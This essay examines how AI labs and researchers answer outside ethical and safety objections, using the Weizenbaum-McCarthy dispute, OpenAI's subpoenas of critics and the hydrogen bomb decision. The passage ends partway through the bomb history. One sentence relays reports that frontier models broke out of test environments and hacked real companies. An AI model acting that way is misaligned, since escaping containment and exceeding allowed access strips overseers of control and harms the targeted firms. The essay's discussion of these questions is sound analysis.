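# How AI researchers and laboratories respond to ethical and safety objections from outside

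## What an outside objection asks for, and what can happen to it

An outside objection is a moral or safety criticism of a line of research from people who neither do the work nor answer to those who direct it. Physicists faced such criticism over nuclear weapons, and biologists faced it over genetic engineering. In AI it goes back at least to the 1970s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written one of the first chatbots, came to criticize much of his own field. The people doing the work tend to respond by questioning the critic, saying that the technology will arrive anyway, placing the responsibility with someone else, pointing to a rival country, setting up a procedure, or changing what they are doing. How they respond also matters in practice, because developers are often the first to learn that a system is dangerous, and people who are used to dismissing warnings may be slow to issue their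 own.

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building AI far smarter than people. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he warned that building such a system with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. Other sceptics complain that doomsday talk draws attention away from more immediate harms and could produce rules that favour the largest companies. LeCun disputes Scher's claim, but the other sceptics could be right without weakening it, because their complaints are about the effects of the warning rather than the effects of the AI.

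Much of the argument now concerns frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks), explain how the company tests its models for them, and state what it will do if it finds one. The company writes the framework, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework, so outsiders have good reason to ask who checks its work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they can monitor safety practices from within. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this.

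### Four demands

Outside critics may ask AI developers to stop the work, limit its use, change its design, or disclose what they know. With facial recognition, for example, one critic may want companies to stop building it, while another may accept the technology but want to keep it from the police. A third, who has found that it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women, may want a better system. A journalist may only want the company to publish the error rates it already has.

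Each demand comes in stronger and weaker versions. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. A laboratory might treat those two requests very differently, since a pause is temporary. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a conditional version, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets and to put safeguards in place before each step up. Limits on use can apply inside a company as well as to its customers. Amodei's proposals for Congress include a rule that would bar AI companies from training new models with their latest ones for 60 to 90 days, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenAi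 повторно предупредуваат за ризиците*, a Macedonian report that relays Bloomberg.

A response that meets one demand can leave another unmet or even make things worse. A company that lowers its system's error rate for dark-skinned women has fully answered a critic who wanted a better system, but it has added to the concern of a critic who fears police surveillance, because the tool now works on more people.

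Published AI ethics principles have usually given critics something to cite when they want a fairer system, but little when they want no system at all. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, by Brown, Larasati and colleagues, reviews research on how AI practitioners think about the effects of their work. It cites a 2022 analysis by Franzke of 70 sets of AI ethics guidelines and principles, which found no real consideration of the possibility that a technology should not exist. It also cites a study of 36 sets of principles by Fjeld and colleagues, which found that rights that let people resist a technology, such as opting out or erasing their data, were less common. The late-2026 proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic depart from that pattern, at least as written.

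### Who counts as outside

Whether someone is an outsider depends on their relation to the work, which can change. Geoffrey Hinton did some of the research that current AI is based on and worked at Google until 2023. He now warns that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, Common Dreams reports. He is an outsider because he has no say in what any laboratory trains, but nobody can plausibly say he doesn't understand neural networks. A former insider does lose access, however, and after a year or two away relies on published results and conversations, like other well-informed outsiders.

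According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. Her argument was the same afterward, but she was now outside the company.

Laboratory employees can also lack standing and have about as little authority over the work as outside protesters. Widder interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists, and found that they often ranked ethics work below the "real" work of building systems. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a critique of AI research culture, argues that the field's idea of legitimacy determines who counts as a "real" AI researcher, and that the field often treats studies of lived experience or harmful consequences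 as secondary or out of scope.

### Three concepts for describing the answers

Scientists do boundary work when they mark who may speak with authority about their field. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, names three occasions for it. A profession may want to expand into territory that others claim, to shut out rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or to protect its autonomy by blaming bad consequences on people outside it.

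Gieryn's example of protected autonomy is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and wanted tighter control over what scientists could circulate. The Academy's panel replied that universities did basic science, which accounted for very little of the leakage, and that most of it came from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. But when the subject was funding, the panel told legislators that basic science was essential to American technology, including military technology, and hinted that it deserved more money. Gieryn declined to call this "bad faith", since science really is both pure and applied. An AI laboratory would be doing the same if it told a critic worried about misuse that a model was basic research, and told its investors that the model was a product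 that would transform the economy.

Techniques of neutralisation come from the study of juvenile crime. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, noticed that young delinquents often feel guilty and often admire honest people, which is odd if they reject the rules they break. Their explanation was that delinquents keep the rules and learn excuses for suspending them. They listed five:

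- denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it")
- denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody")
- denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them")
- condemnation of the condemners, which turns attention to the motives and conduct of the people who disapprove
- appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself")

Sykes and Matza thought that these excuses come before the act as well as after it, and help to make it possible. An engineer who tells himself, before joining a project, that a competitor would build the same system anyway is denying responsibility in their sense. He sees himself as a billiard ball pushed along by other forces. The comparison with delinquents is limited, because a boy who steals a car mostly accepts the rule he is breaking, while an AI researcher may sincerely believe that the work is good and the objector mistaken, and so have no guilt to neutralise.

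The psychologist Albert Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the reasoning that lets people carry on with conduct their own standards would condemn. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes four ways people do this. They can make the conduct seem acceptable by citing a worthy purpose, using a euphemism or comparing it with something worse. They can obscure their own part in it. They can ignore, minimise or dispute the harm. Or they can devalue and blame the victims. Division of labour makes it easier for people to obscure their part, because when an organisation splits a task into routine pieces that each look harmless, people attend to the details and efficiency of their own piece. Widder asked an interviewee who made deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or video of real people, whether his community had ever discussed ethics. He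 didn't think so. He said the talk was mostly technical, and compared the craft to handling photographic plates in the nineteenth century.

*Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) offers evidence that whole industries reason this way. It examined internal documents and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and from industries whose work causes silicosis, a lung disease. The study looked for modes of disengagement such as disparaging critics, and each industry used all but one of them.

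Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, doubt that such findings show people suspending their moral principles. People often break one principle to keep another, as when someone lies to save a life, and they often feel torn while doing it. A confident public defence is also not good evidence of an easy conscience, because people defending themselves are especially unlikely to admit doubt. This last criticism applies less to the internal documents in the 2009 study. Applying the concept to AI raises a harder problem. With tobacco and lead, medical research had established the harm, so an analyst could tell whether a company was disputing the facts or correcting them. Some of the most serious objections to frontier AI are forecasts, and a person who disputes a forecast may just expect a different outcome.

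### The path an objection takes

People responding to an objection usually consider first who is making it and in what form. Widder describes how Joy Buolamwini and Gebru measured disparities by gender and skin type in facial recognition systems, and how their figures came to be used in congressional testimony. By contrast, interviewees who argued from their own experience often found that colleagues did not treat their complaints as legitimate. Widder recruited partly through referrals and discloses that he has organised against surveillance technology, so his interviews are better evidence of how this happens than of how often it happens.

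If the source is accepted, someone has to answer the objection or deflect it. Deflection can be unintentional, because an objection can become narrower as it passes through an organisation. Brown and colleagues cite a study of 21 AI practitioners in Australia who were more concerned with legal compliance than with the broader ethical implications of their systems. This narrows an ethical question to a legal one, which a company can hand to its lawyers.

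The organisation may then create a procedure. A well-known example is the model card, a short standard document that describes how a model performs and for whom. Critics can look there for figures, but such a procedure can also become paperwork that continues for years without affecting decisions about what to build. Widder's interviewees described ethics questionnaires and model cards as chores to finish before a release. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the steps for one product, and her colleagues then left them to her every time.

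Sometimes the work itself changes. At the end of November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off work on a new model for at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. It is hard to tell whether outside critics influenced the decision. Denar.mk notes that the announcement came two weeks after Anthropic's stock market flotation, and that Democratic wins in the midterm elections and public worry about AI had made new regulation more likely.

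Last, someone may or may not flag a risk, which means telling people who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation, about a hazard they have found. This can happen independently of the earlier steps. A company can quietly fix a model without telling anyone what was wrong with it, or publish an alarming test result and carry on as before. An objection can also be dropped at any step, and if people dismiss it because of who raised it, they never consider its content.

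### Three questions for any response

Sykes and Matza said they were concerned only with an excuse's function, not its validity. That is reasonable for a theory of delinquency, but someone deciding whether to believe a laboratory also needs to know whether its response is valid. It helps to ask whether the response's factual claim is true, whether the response answers the objection, and what it predicts about the speaker's conduct.

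LeCun replies to fears of a takeover by calling them overblown. If he is right, that answers Scher's objection directly, so what matters is whether the claim is true. TVW mentions reports of frontier models breaking out of their test environments and hacking into real companies. These reports make it harder to claim that developers have their systems well under control, though they fall far short of showing that a takeover is likely. LeCun also thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". Someone who believes that should resist concentrated control even where his own employer would gain from it, and outsiders can watch whether he does.

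The question about conduct is useful because outsiders can answer it without knowing what a company's staff privately think. If a company tells its critics that its tests will catch a dangerous model, it should finish the tests before each release, and the results should sometimes delay one. If they never do, critics have grounds to doubt the assurance, even if the staff sincerely believe it.

Nearly every response serves the interests of the person who gives it. A researcher who thinks the danger is small gets to keep an interesting and well-paid job. That is a reason to check the claim more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. The Academy's panel had an obvious stake in free publication and may still have been right about where the Soviet Union was getting its technology. The same applies to warnings. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear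 it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

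## Questioning the critic's competence and motives

People who dislike an objection can question the critic's competence or motives. The argument in 1976 over Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* was mostly about his motives. Many of the drafts and letters that computer scientists exchanged about the book survive, and they show which accusations the scientists still stood by after Weizenbaum replied.

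Weizenbaum was a professor at MIT who had released a chatbot called ELIZA ten years earlier. It imitated a therapist, often by turning what the user typed into a question. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts that his secretary, who had seen him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. This disturbed him, but some of his colleagues were pleased and predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone.

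### Weizenbaum's claim and McCarthy's charges

In the book Weizenbaum argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers. He had several independent reasons. The simplest is that nobody knows how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give one a task that demands wisdom. That reason would no longer apply if someone built a wise computer. He also argued that a computer has to learn about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in some human affairs. He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but he didn't think more intelligence would remove this difference.

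Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy goes further, because it could hold even if patients seemed to improve. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) explained that he feared patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of what a person is would harm the whole culture. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm it does.

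John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", criticized both Weizenbaum's book and Weizenbaum himself. In a draft review from March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his views hard to determine. He also wrote that the book owed much to the new left, the radical student and anti-war movement of the 1960s, and warned outside readers that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. He thought Weizenbaum was helping people who wanted power over what scientists could study.

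Weizenbaum replied that "new left" was being used as "pinko" and "commie" had been not long before. He called the charge about appointments bizarre and absurd, and disowned several opinions that McCarthy had attributed to him. McCarthy had claimed that Weizenbaum wanted researchers to give up on any problem they hadn't solved in twenty years. In response, Weizenbaum quoted a passage from his book that warned against calling things impossible because of present ignorance. He also denied having written that the Defense Department paid for speech recognition research in order to listen to telephone calls. He had written that the department saw the research as a step toward an automated battlefield, and had added, as his own opinion, that governments and other large organisations would use speech recognition for snooping.

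Weizenbaum attacked people's motives too. McCarthy quoted a line from Weizenbaum's book about scientists who use the slogan "knowledge for its own sake" for "self-serving ends", and asked who in computer science Weizenbaum meant.

### What McCarthy withdrew and what he kept

McCarthy answered two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He agreed that his sentence about the new left wasn't central and that he would have to cut it unless he could make it clearer. But he refused to drop the underlying point, because he wanted to defend the Defense Department and thought scientists' estrangement from it had hurt the country. He offered to stop defending the department if Weizenbaum removed his attacks on it, a trade that would not have required either man to change what he had written about computer therapy.

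McCarthy said he should reformulate his comment on appointments. He now argued that the book, whatever Weizenbaum intended, encouraged MIT's linguists to consider only their own followers when hiring. McCarthy could defend this claim about the book's effect without knowing Weizenbaum's motives, but it still has no bearing on whether a computer should treat patients.

McCarthy kept his charge that the technology assessment movement, which wanted experts to review the social effects of new technology, was wrongly seeking the power to approve scientific work. He reasoned that once people regard a line of research as obscene, they start to ask how to prevent it. His example was the work of Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had been developing computer therapy. This was probably McCarthy's strongest charge, since a scientist can reasonably ask who would enforce a moral rule about research, and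 how. But it is an objection to a remedy, and Weizenbaum could be right that computer therapy harms people even if a board with the power to forbid research would be a disaster.

McCarthy also maintained that the book was incoherent. When Weizenbaum produced quotations that contradicted McCarthy's reading, McCarthy agreed that they were in the book and counted them as more evidence of inconsistency. He may have been right about the book, but such a charge is hard for an author to answer, because any passage quoted in defense can be counted as further evidence for it.

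McCarthy conceded more on substance. He had called science the main source of knowledge, and Weizenbaum asked whether science was how McCarthy knew who his father was. McCarthy admitted the misstatement and offered a narrower claim about general knowledge, but said he wasn't satisfied with that either. He answered the argument that computers must remain alien by citing people who are both deaf and blind yet develop views of the world much like everyone else's. The comparison is limited, since those people have human bodies and usually grow up among other humans. The two men were closer on therapy than their tone suggests. McCarthy supported no existing program and thought the work premature, but he didn't think it was wrong in itself.

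John McCarthy saw that trading polemics drew attention to verbal slips and away from better-considered positions. He challenged Weizenbaum to a debate that would, if possible, leave out the Defense Department, academic politics and the sources of either man's views. One of his proposed questions was whether it is immoral to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, if the usual medical precautions are taken. He had also asked how a graduate student could be sure that his research wouldn't count as obscene. Both are good questions that can be answered without knowing why Weizenbaum wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

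### Reviews by Kuipers, Lederberg and Buchanan

Other researchers took the book's argument more seriously, even when they disliked how Weizenbaum had made it. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory wrote to McCarthy that McCarthy's review was very well done, and enclosed *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976), which restated the concerns he thought Weizenbaum's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured. One concern was responsibility. Kuipers wrote that a human must answer for anything a machine does until we know what it would mean for a computer to answer for its actions.

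Kuipers also agreed that a computer should not be a psychiatrist or a judge, though on technical rather than moral grounds. He thought professionals need to share a good deal of culture with their clients, and he expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and even an intelligent computer. He gave less weight to the worry that programmers might build intelligent machines without understanding how they worked, because he thought the problems were too hard to solve without a deep theory. Large language models have made that worry look better founded than it did in 1976.

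Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, thought much of Weizenbaum's case against AI consisted of repeated assertions of personal faith. He made an exception for the idea that compassion and judgment come from a lifetime of being human. In a revised version, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he added a passage on computer therapy, asking whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them knew they were talking to themselves and found it useful. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helped. He was sceptical, but wouldn't treat his scepticism as proof. Answering these questions would test part of Weizenbaum's objection, but a trial that measured only symptoms would miss the change in self-image that Weizenbaum feared most.

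Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, did something that McCarthy had said was difficult, and pinned the argument down. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set it out in three steps:

- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore experience that language can't describe.
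- It is therefore wrong to have computers do work that requires understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan doubted that the opening premise was as simple as it looked, since we sometimes want others to treat us anonymously, as when we vote. Weizenbaum's remarks about surgeons suggest an answer. He told McCarthy that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into a patient, but should keep a sense of the patient as a whole person. An election official can likewise count anonymous ballots without thinking of voters as nothing more than ballots. If computers can't have that wider view of a person, they differ from the surgeon and the official. The argument then rests heavily on the claim about what computers can never understand, which McCarthy rejected.

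Buchanan most harshly criticized what he called the book's anti-rationalism. Weizenbaum had discussed research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and asked why anyone should need to explain the duty not to treat life as an object. Buchanan replied that scientists owe the public their reasons whether they stop a line of research or continue it, because voters and legislators otherwise have no way to make an informed decision. He still concluded that the book deserved discussion.

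By September Stanford was preparing to publish the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan together. In a letter to Buchanan, Weizenbaum (1976) withdrew his response to Lederberg, who had revised his review. Lederberg (1976) said he had changed one sentence after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended reading. The sentence was probably one in Lederberg's first version (1976) saying that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In the revised text, Lederberg warns instead that giving up human responsibility for moral decisions could lead to another holocaust.

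Weizenbaum replied in detail to McCarthy, who had insulted him and seemed to him unwilling to correct his review. He did not reply to Buchanan, who had reconstructed his argument. He found Buchanan's review inoffensive and deep, so he wasn't moved by anger to answer it, and he didn't expect to find the time to answer it carefully.

### When the critic comes from another discipline

Weizenbaum's understanding of computers was hard to question, which may be why so much of the dispute was about his politics and allies. McCarthy could question the competence of philosophers and sociologists more directly. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) noted that the philosopher S. G. Shanker had written 124 notes without citing any technical work on AI from the previous thirty years. Brian Bloomfield had described the culture of AI from other people's books,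 and McCarthy saw no sign that he had talked to any researchers. Another contributor had confused the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, an early landmark of the field, with a volume of papers.

These criticisms are fair, because the contributors were making claims about what AI researchers did and thought. McCarthy also said he would have been satisfied if historians had interviewed the participants and read old grant proposals, and if philosophers had named the easiest task they thought a computer couldn't do. He was more respectful toward H. M. Collins, a sociologist who had offered a concrete case. In a cricket match, one side accidentally had an extra man on the field, and the referee had to go beyond the rule book to decide what to do. McCarthy disagreed that this was beyond computers, but he accepted it as a challenge and didn't hold Collins's profession against him.

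Competence to make a moral criticism is harder to judge. In *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) trace many quarrels over AI ethics to a clash between two outlooks, which they call atomist and holist. Atomists keep facts and values apart, and see researchers as puzzle solvers who report results and leave policy-makers to decide how to use them. Holists think that facts and values can't be separated, and that researchers are stewards who owe the public a warning about dangers that others may not be able to see. The quarrel began when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, decided to require a statement of broader impact with each paper from 2020. Holists saw this as a way to clarify shared values, while atomists were more likely to see it as a burden on research, imposed according to standards from outside the field.

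Greene and colleagues describe types and did not survey researchers, so we can't infer from their account how many people hold either view. Real people also fit the types imperfectly. McCarthy sounds like an atomist when he says that bad results come from wrong assumptions and are no reason to criticise rationality. But his *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) makes a moral case for research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. He thought that the work made nuclear war less likely, and that Weizenbaum's criticism of the people doing it was unwarranted unless Weizenbaum addressed that belief. This is a sensible rule for critics, and researchers who reject a moral criticism should follow it too.

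A serious argument for atomism is that experts in a science usually come to agree on its central facts, while people who study ethics go on disagreeing, so a researcher may doubt that an ethics reviewer knows anything he doesn't. But under atomism, questions of value belong to someone other than the scientist, so a researcher who relies on it can't dismiss policy-makers or ethicists because they aren't scientists. He can correct their facts, but he then has to leave the questions of value to them.

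Technologists often judge an ethical claim by whether it is put in objective terms. One engineer Widder interviewed disliked his organisation's model card template because different people might answer the same questions differently. His team was trying to automate the cards, and he wasn't sure the process needed a person at all. A deepfake creator said he wanted an "objective" debate about the technology. He acknowledged that perhaps 90 percent of deepfakes were pornography, then played down the problem by saying nobody knew how many people made them and the quality was poor.

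Numbers and citations don't always persuade people, however. A woman of colour who worked on virtual reality asked her team to let users change the colour of the software's white hands, and to support people with one hand. She began by citing papers on how diversity brings users back to a product. When that failed, she described what it was like to see white hands in place of her own, though she worried that colleagues would attribute her view to her identity. They eventually told her that nobody had asked for the features, and the team made the hands grey. She seems to have lacked a paying customer who wanted the change.

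### Russell's catalogue of dismissals

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, collects replies to a different objection, that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control. He sorts many of the replies into denial and deflection. Some people deny the danger by saying that superhuman AI is impossible, that it is too early to worry, or that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others deflect by saying that nobody can control research, changing the subject to AI's benefits, or suggesting that it is better not to mention the risks.

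Most of these replies are about AI, but two are about the critic: that experts know better, and that people who worry are Luddites. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Russell answers that people who have raised such concerns include Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who cannot sensibly be called ignorant of computing or hostile to it. He compares the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction.

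A list of famous names is enough to refute the claim that only ignorant people worry, but it doesn't show that the worry is justified. Turing and Wiener also died long before anyone built a system like today's. Russell chose his examples as a critic of the field, and several are easy to refute. His catalogue is therefore a good guide to the kinds of reply people give, but weak evidence of how common they are.

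### Subpoenas and accusations of regulatory capture

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to ask about its critics' funding. NBC News reported that October that the company had subpoenaed at least seven non-profit organisations that had criticised it. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure. One of the non-profits was Encode, a small group that had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

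Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on Musk's side and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that the episode didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

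OpenAI had a legitimate interest in some of this information, because a judge should know if a competitor has secretly paid for a brief that claims to speak for the public. The suspicion had some basis in at least one case, since the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, had accepted a large donation from Musk in 2015. Messages to legislators about a state safety law have much less to do with who was behind the lawsuit. Whatever the company intends, a small organisation has to spend money and time answering a subpoena, and other groups may decide it is safer not to criticise.

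A critic's funding matters most when others can't check the critic's claims. If an organisation says it has seen dangerous test results but can't publish them, listeners have to rely on its honesty and should want to know who funds it. Its funding matters much less if it publishes the evidence. A payment from Musk would have been a reason to check Encode's brief for omissions, but anyone could still have read the brief and judged whether its argument about the restructuring was sound. Similarly, a critic's inexperience is a good reason to doubt her prediction of what a model will do, but not to ignore an error rate that she has measured and others can measure again.

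Industry figures make the same kind of accusation against each other. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their industry to suit themselves. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The suspicion has some basis, because companies do sometimes lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. Meta had its own interest in avoiding strict rules, because it was releasing models openly and such rules could have made that harder.

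People can examine a rule's effect without settling anyone's motives. Dario Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption counts against the claim that this law was designed to crush start-ups. It doesn't show whether the next bill would favour large companies, which would require reading that bill, or whether the dangers Anthropic describes are real, which would require testing the models.

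## "It can be done" and "someone will do it anyway"

Researchers can also answer an objection without mentioning the critic. They may say that the problem is too interesting to leave alone, that somebody will solve it anyway, or that working on it is not wrong. People often treat these claims as the same, although the first is about motive, the second is a prediction, and the third is a judgment that the work is permissible.

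A problem gets solved only if enough capable people find it interesting, someone funds them, and nobody with power stops them. Psychologists could learn a great deal by raising children in isolation, and they know how to do it, but they don't. The feasibility argument, which says that people should pursue a capability because they can achieve it, overlooks cases like this. To show that the work is permissible, a researcher must also argue that the result is worth having whatever people do with it, or that people will use it well. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most consistent supporter among the physicists, made roughly this kind of argument. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision to build the bomb, quotes a 1955 article in which he called it scientists' duty to explore and explain. He was confident that the public would be good and wise enough to control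 whatever scientists found.

The inevitability argument, that a technology will arrive whatever any one developer does, doesn't justify building it either. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't excuse murder. A developer who wants an excuse also needs the replaceability argument, that his refusal would change nothing because someone else would do the work. And he has to assume that only his effect on the outcome matters morally, not who does the harm.

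Teller's own prediction was more limited. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", but he also said that physicists could delay it by some years. Such a delay may matter a lot if governments use it to negotiate, so even someone who accepted Teller's forecast could have had a good reason to refuse.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1951

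An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which American physicists called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and its designers can keep making it more powerful by adding fuel. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked President Truman whether to build one, it expected a Super to obliterate 100 square miles or more. Its report appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

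Physicists repeatedly changed their minds about the Super. Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, supported it during the war. Soon after Hiroshima they joined two colleagues in advising against it, saying they would rather lose a war than win one by causing such a disaster. By 1947 both backed work on it again, Oppenheimer with some reluctance. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Teller and others called for an all-out effort.

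On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard, that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon and that they had always known it had to be done. Nine days later he backed a recommendation that the United States renounce it completely. Oppenheimer later said that Conant's firm opposition did much to change his mind. So a scientist who says that something has to be done may partly be describing his colleagues' mood, which can change quickly.

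The physicists Isidor Rabi and Enrico Fermi sat on the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission under Oppenheimer's chairmanship. The committee met in Washington on October 29 and 30, 1949, to discuss the hydrogen bomb. On Saturday, Rabi said that the government would decide to go ahead and that the only question was who would be willing to join in. Fermi thought that scientists had to explore the weapon but could leave open whether anyone should use it. By Sunday, both had written against building it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

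The committee opposed the Super even though it gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. Its main objection was moral. Its members believed that the Super would go much further than the atomic bomb toward a policy of exterminating civilians. They also complained that engineers couldn't run useful experiments short of a full test, and that the weapon might cost more than atomic bombs for the same area of damage.

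The members split over what to do about the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", and that American atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet attack. They also hoped the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war by holding back.

Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made renunciation conditional. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They expected that a country that cheated would need to test the weapon, and that others could probably detect the test without on-site inspectors. This was a good reply to the inevitability argument because it treated the other side's decision as something Americans could influence and check.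 Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both positions. Fermi and Rabi never explained why the United States would need the Super if the Soviets had one, and none of the members explained why they had accepted slow work on it since 1947 and now wanted to stop.

### The case for matching the Soviet Union

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, put the opposing case to his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth in written questions. Smyth agreed that it was reasonable to presume the Soviets could build a Super, and that they might try. Strauss also asked whether the United States could then risk not having one. Smyth answered, "I don't know", and asked whether the country could risk an international situation that it had helped to create.

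Smyth could accept Strauss's forecast and still hesitate, because Strauss also had to show that a Super would make the United States safer once the Soviets had one too. The committee's majority thought that atomic bombs already provided that protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, telling Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon and that a Super could deter a war. Karl Compton, a physicist who chaired the Defense Department's research board, argued that abstaining without inspections was foolish because nobody could trust the Soviets.

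Senator Brien McMahon challenged the moral distinction between the Super and atomic bombs, asking how burning 1,000 square miles with one Super differed from destroying the same area with 143 atomic bombs. This is a hard question for anyone who supported the atomic arsenal, as the committee did. Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority, replied that he didn't need to prove that one bomb was moral and the other immoral. If the country's moral position was already bad, he asked, why not make it better rather than worse?

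DuBridge also calculated that a Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area, because the area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy. He estimated that the materials and reactor time for each Super could instead produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for further costs, he thought a Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed, and he doubted that many targets were big enough to need one.

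The Commission voted three to two against the Super in November. On January 31, 1950, Truman approved work on it after a seven-minute meeting. Galison and Bernstein call his decision virtually inevitable, but their reasons concern Truman and his political situation rather than physics. They cite his own inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for the judgment of Dean Acheson, his secretary of state.

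### The refusals and the Teller-Ulam design

Los Alamos struggled to recruit physicists even after Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work on the atomic bomb, told the laboratory that developing the new weapon was morally wrong and unwise, and that he would stay out of discussions about it unless war changed his mind. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, complained that divisions among leading physicists were making it hard to recruit others. John Wheeler moved part of the work to Princeton because too few theorists would come to Los Alamos. He tried to recruit Richard Feynman by telling him that he would make a bigger proportional difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country, but Feynman declined.

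The work was going badly too. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1950 suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. After the Korean War began that summer, Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, though he still hoped that the bomb would prove impossible.

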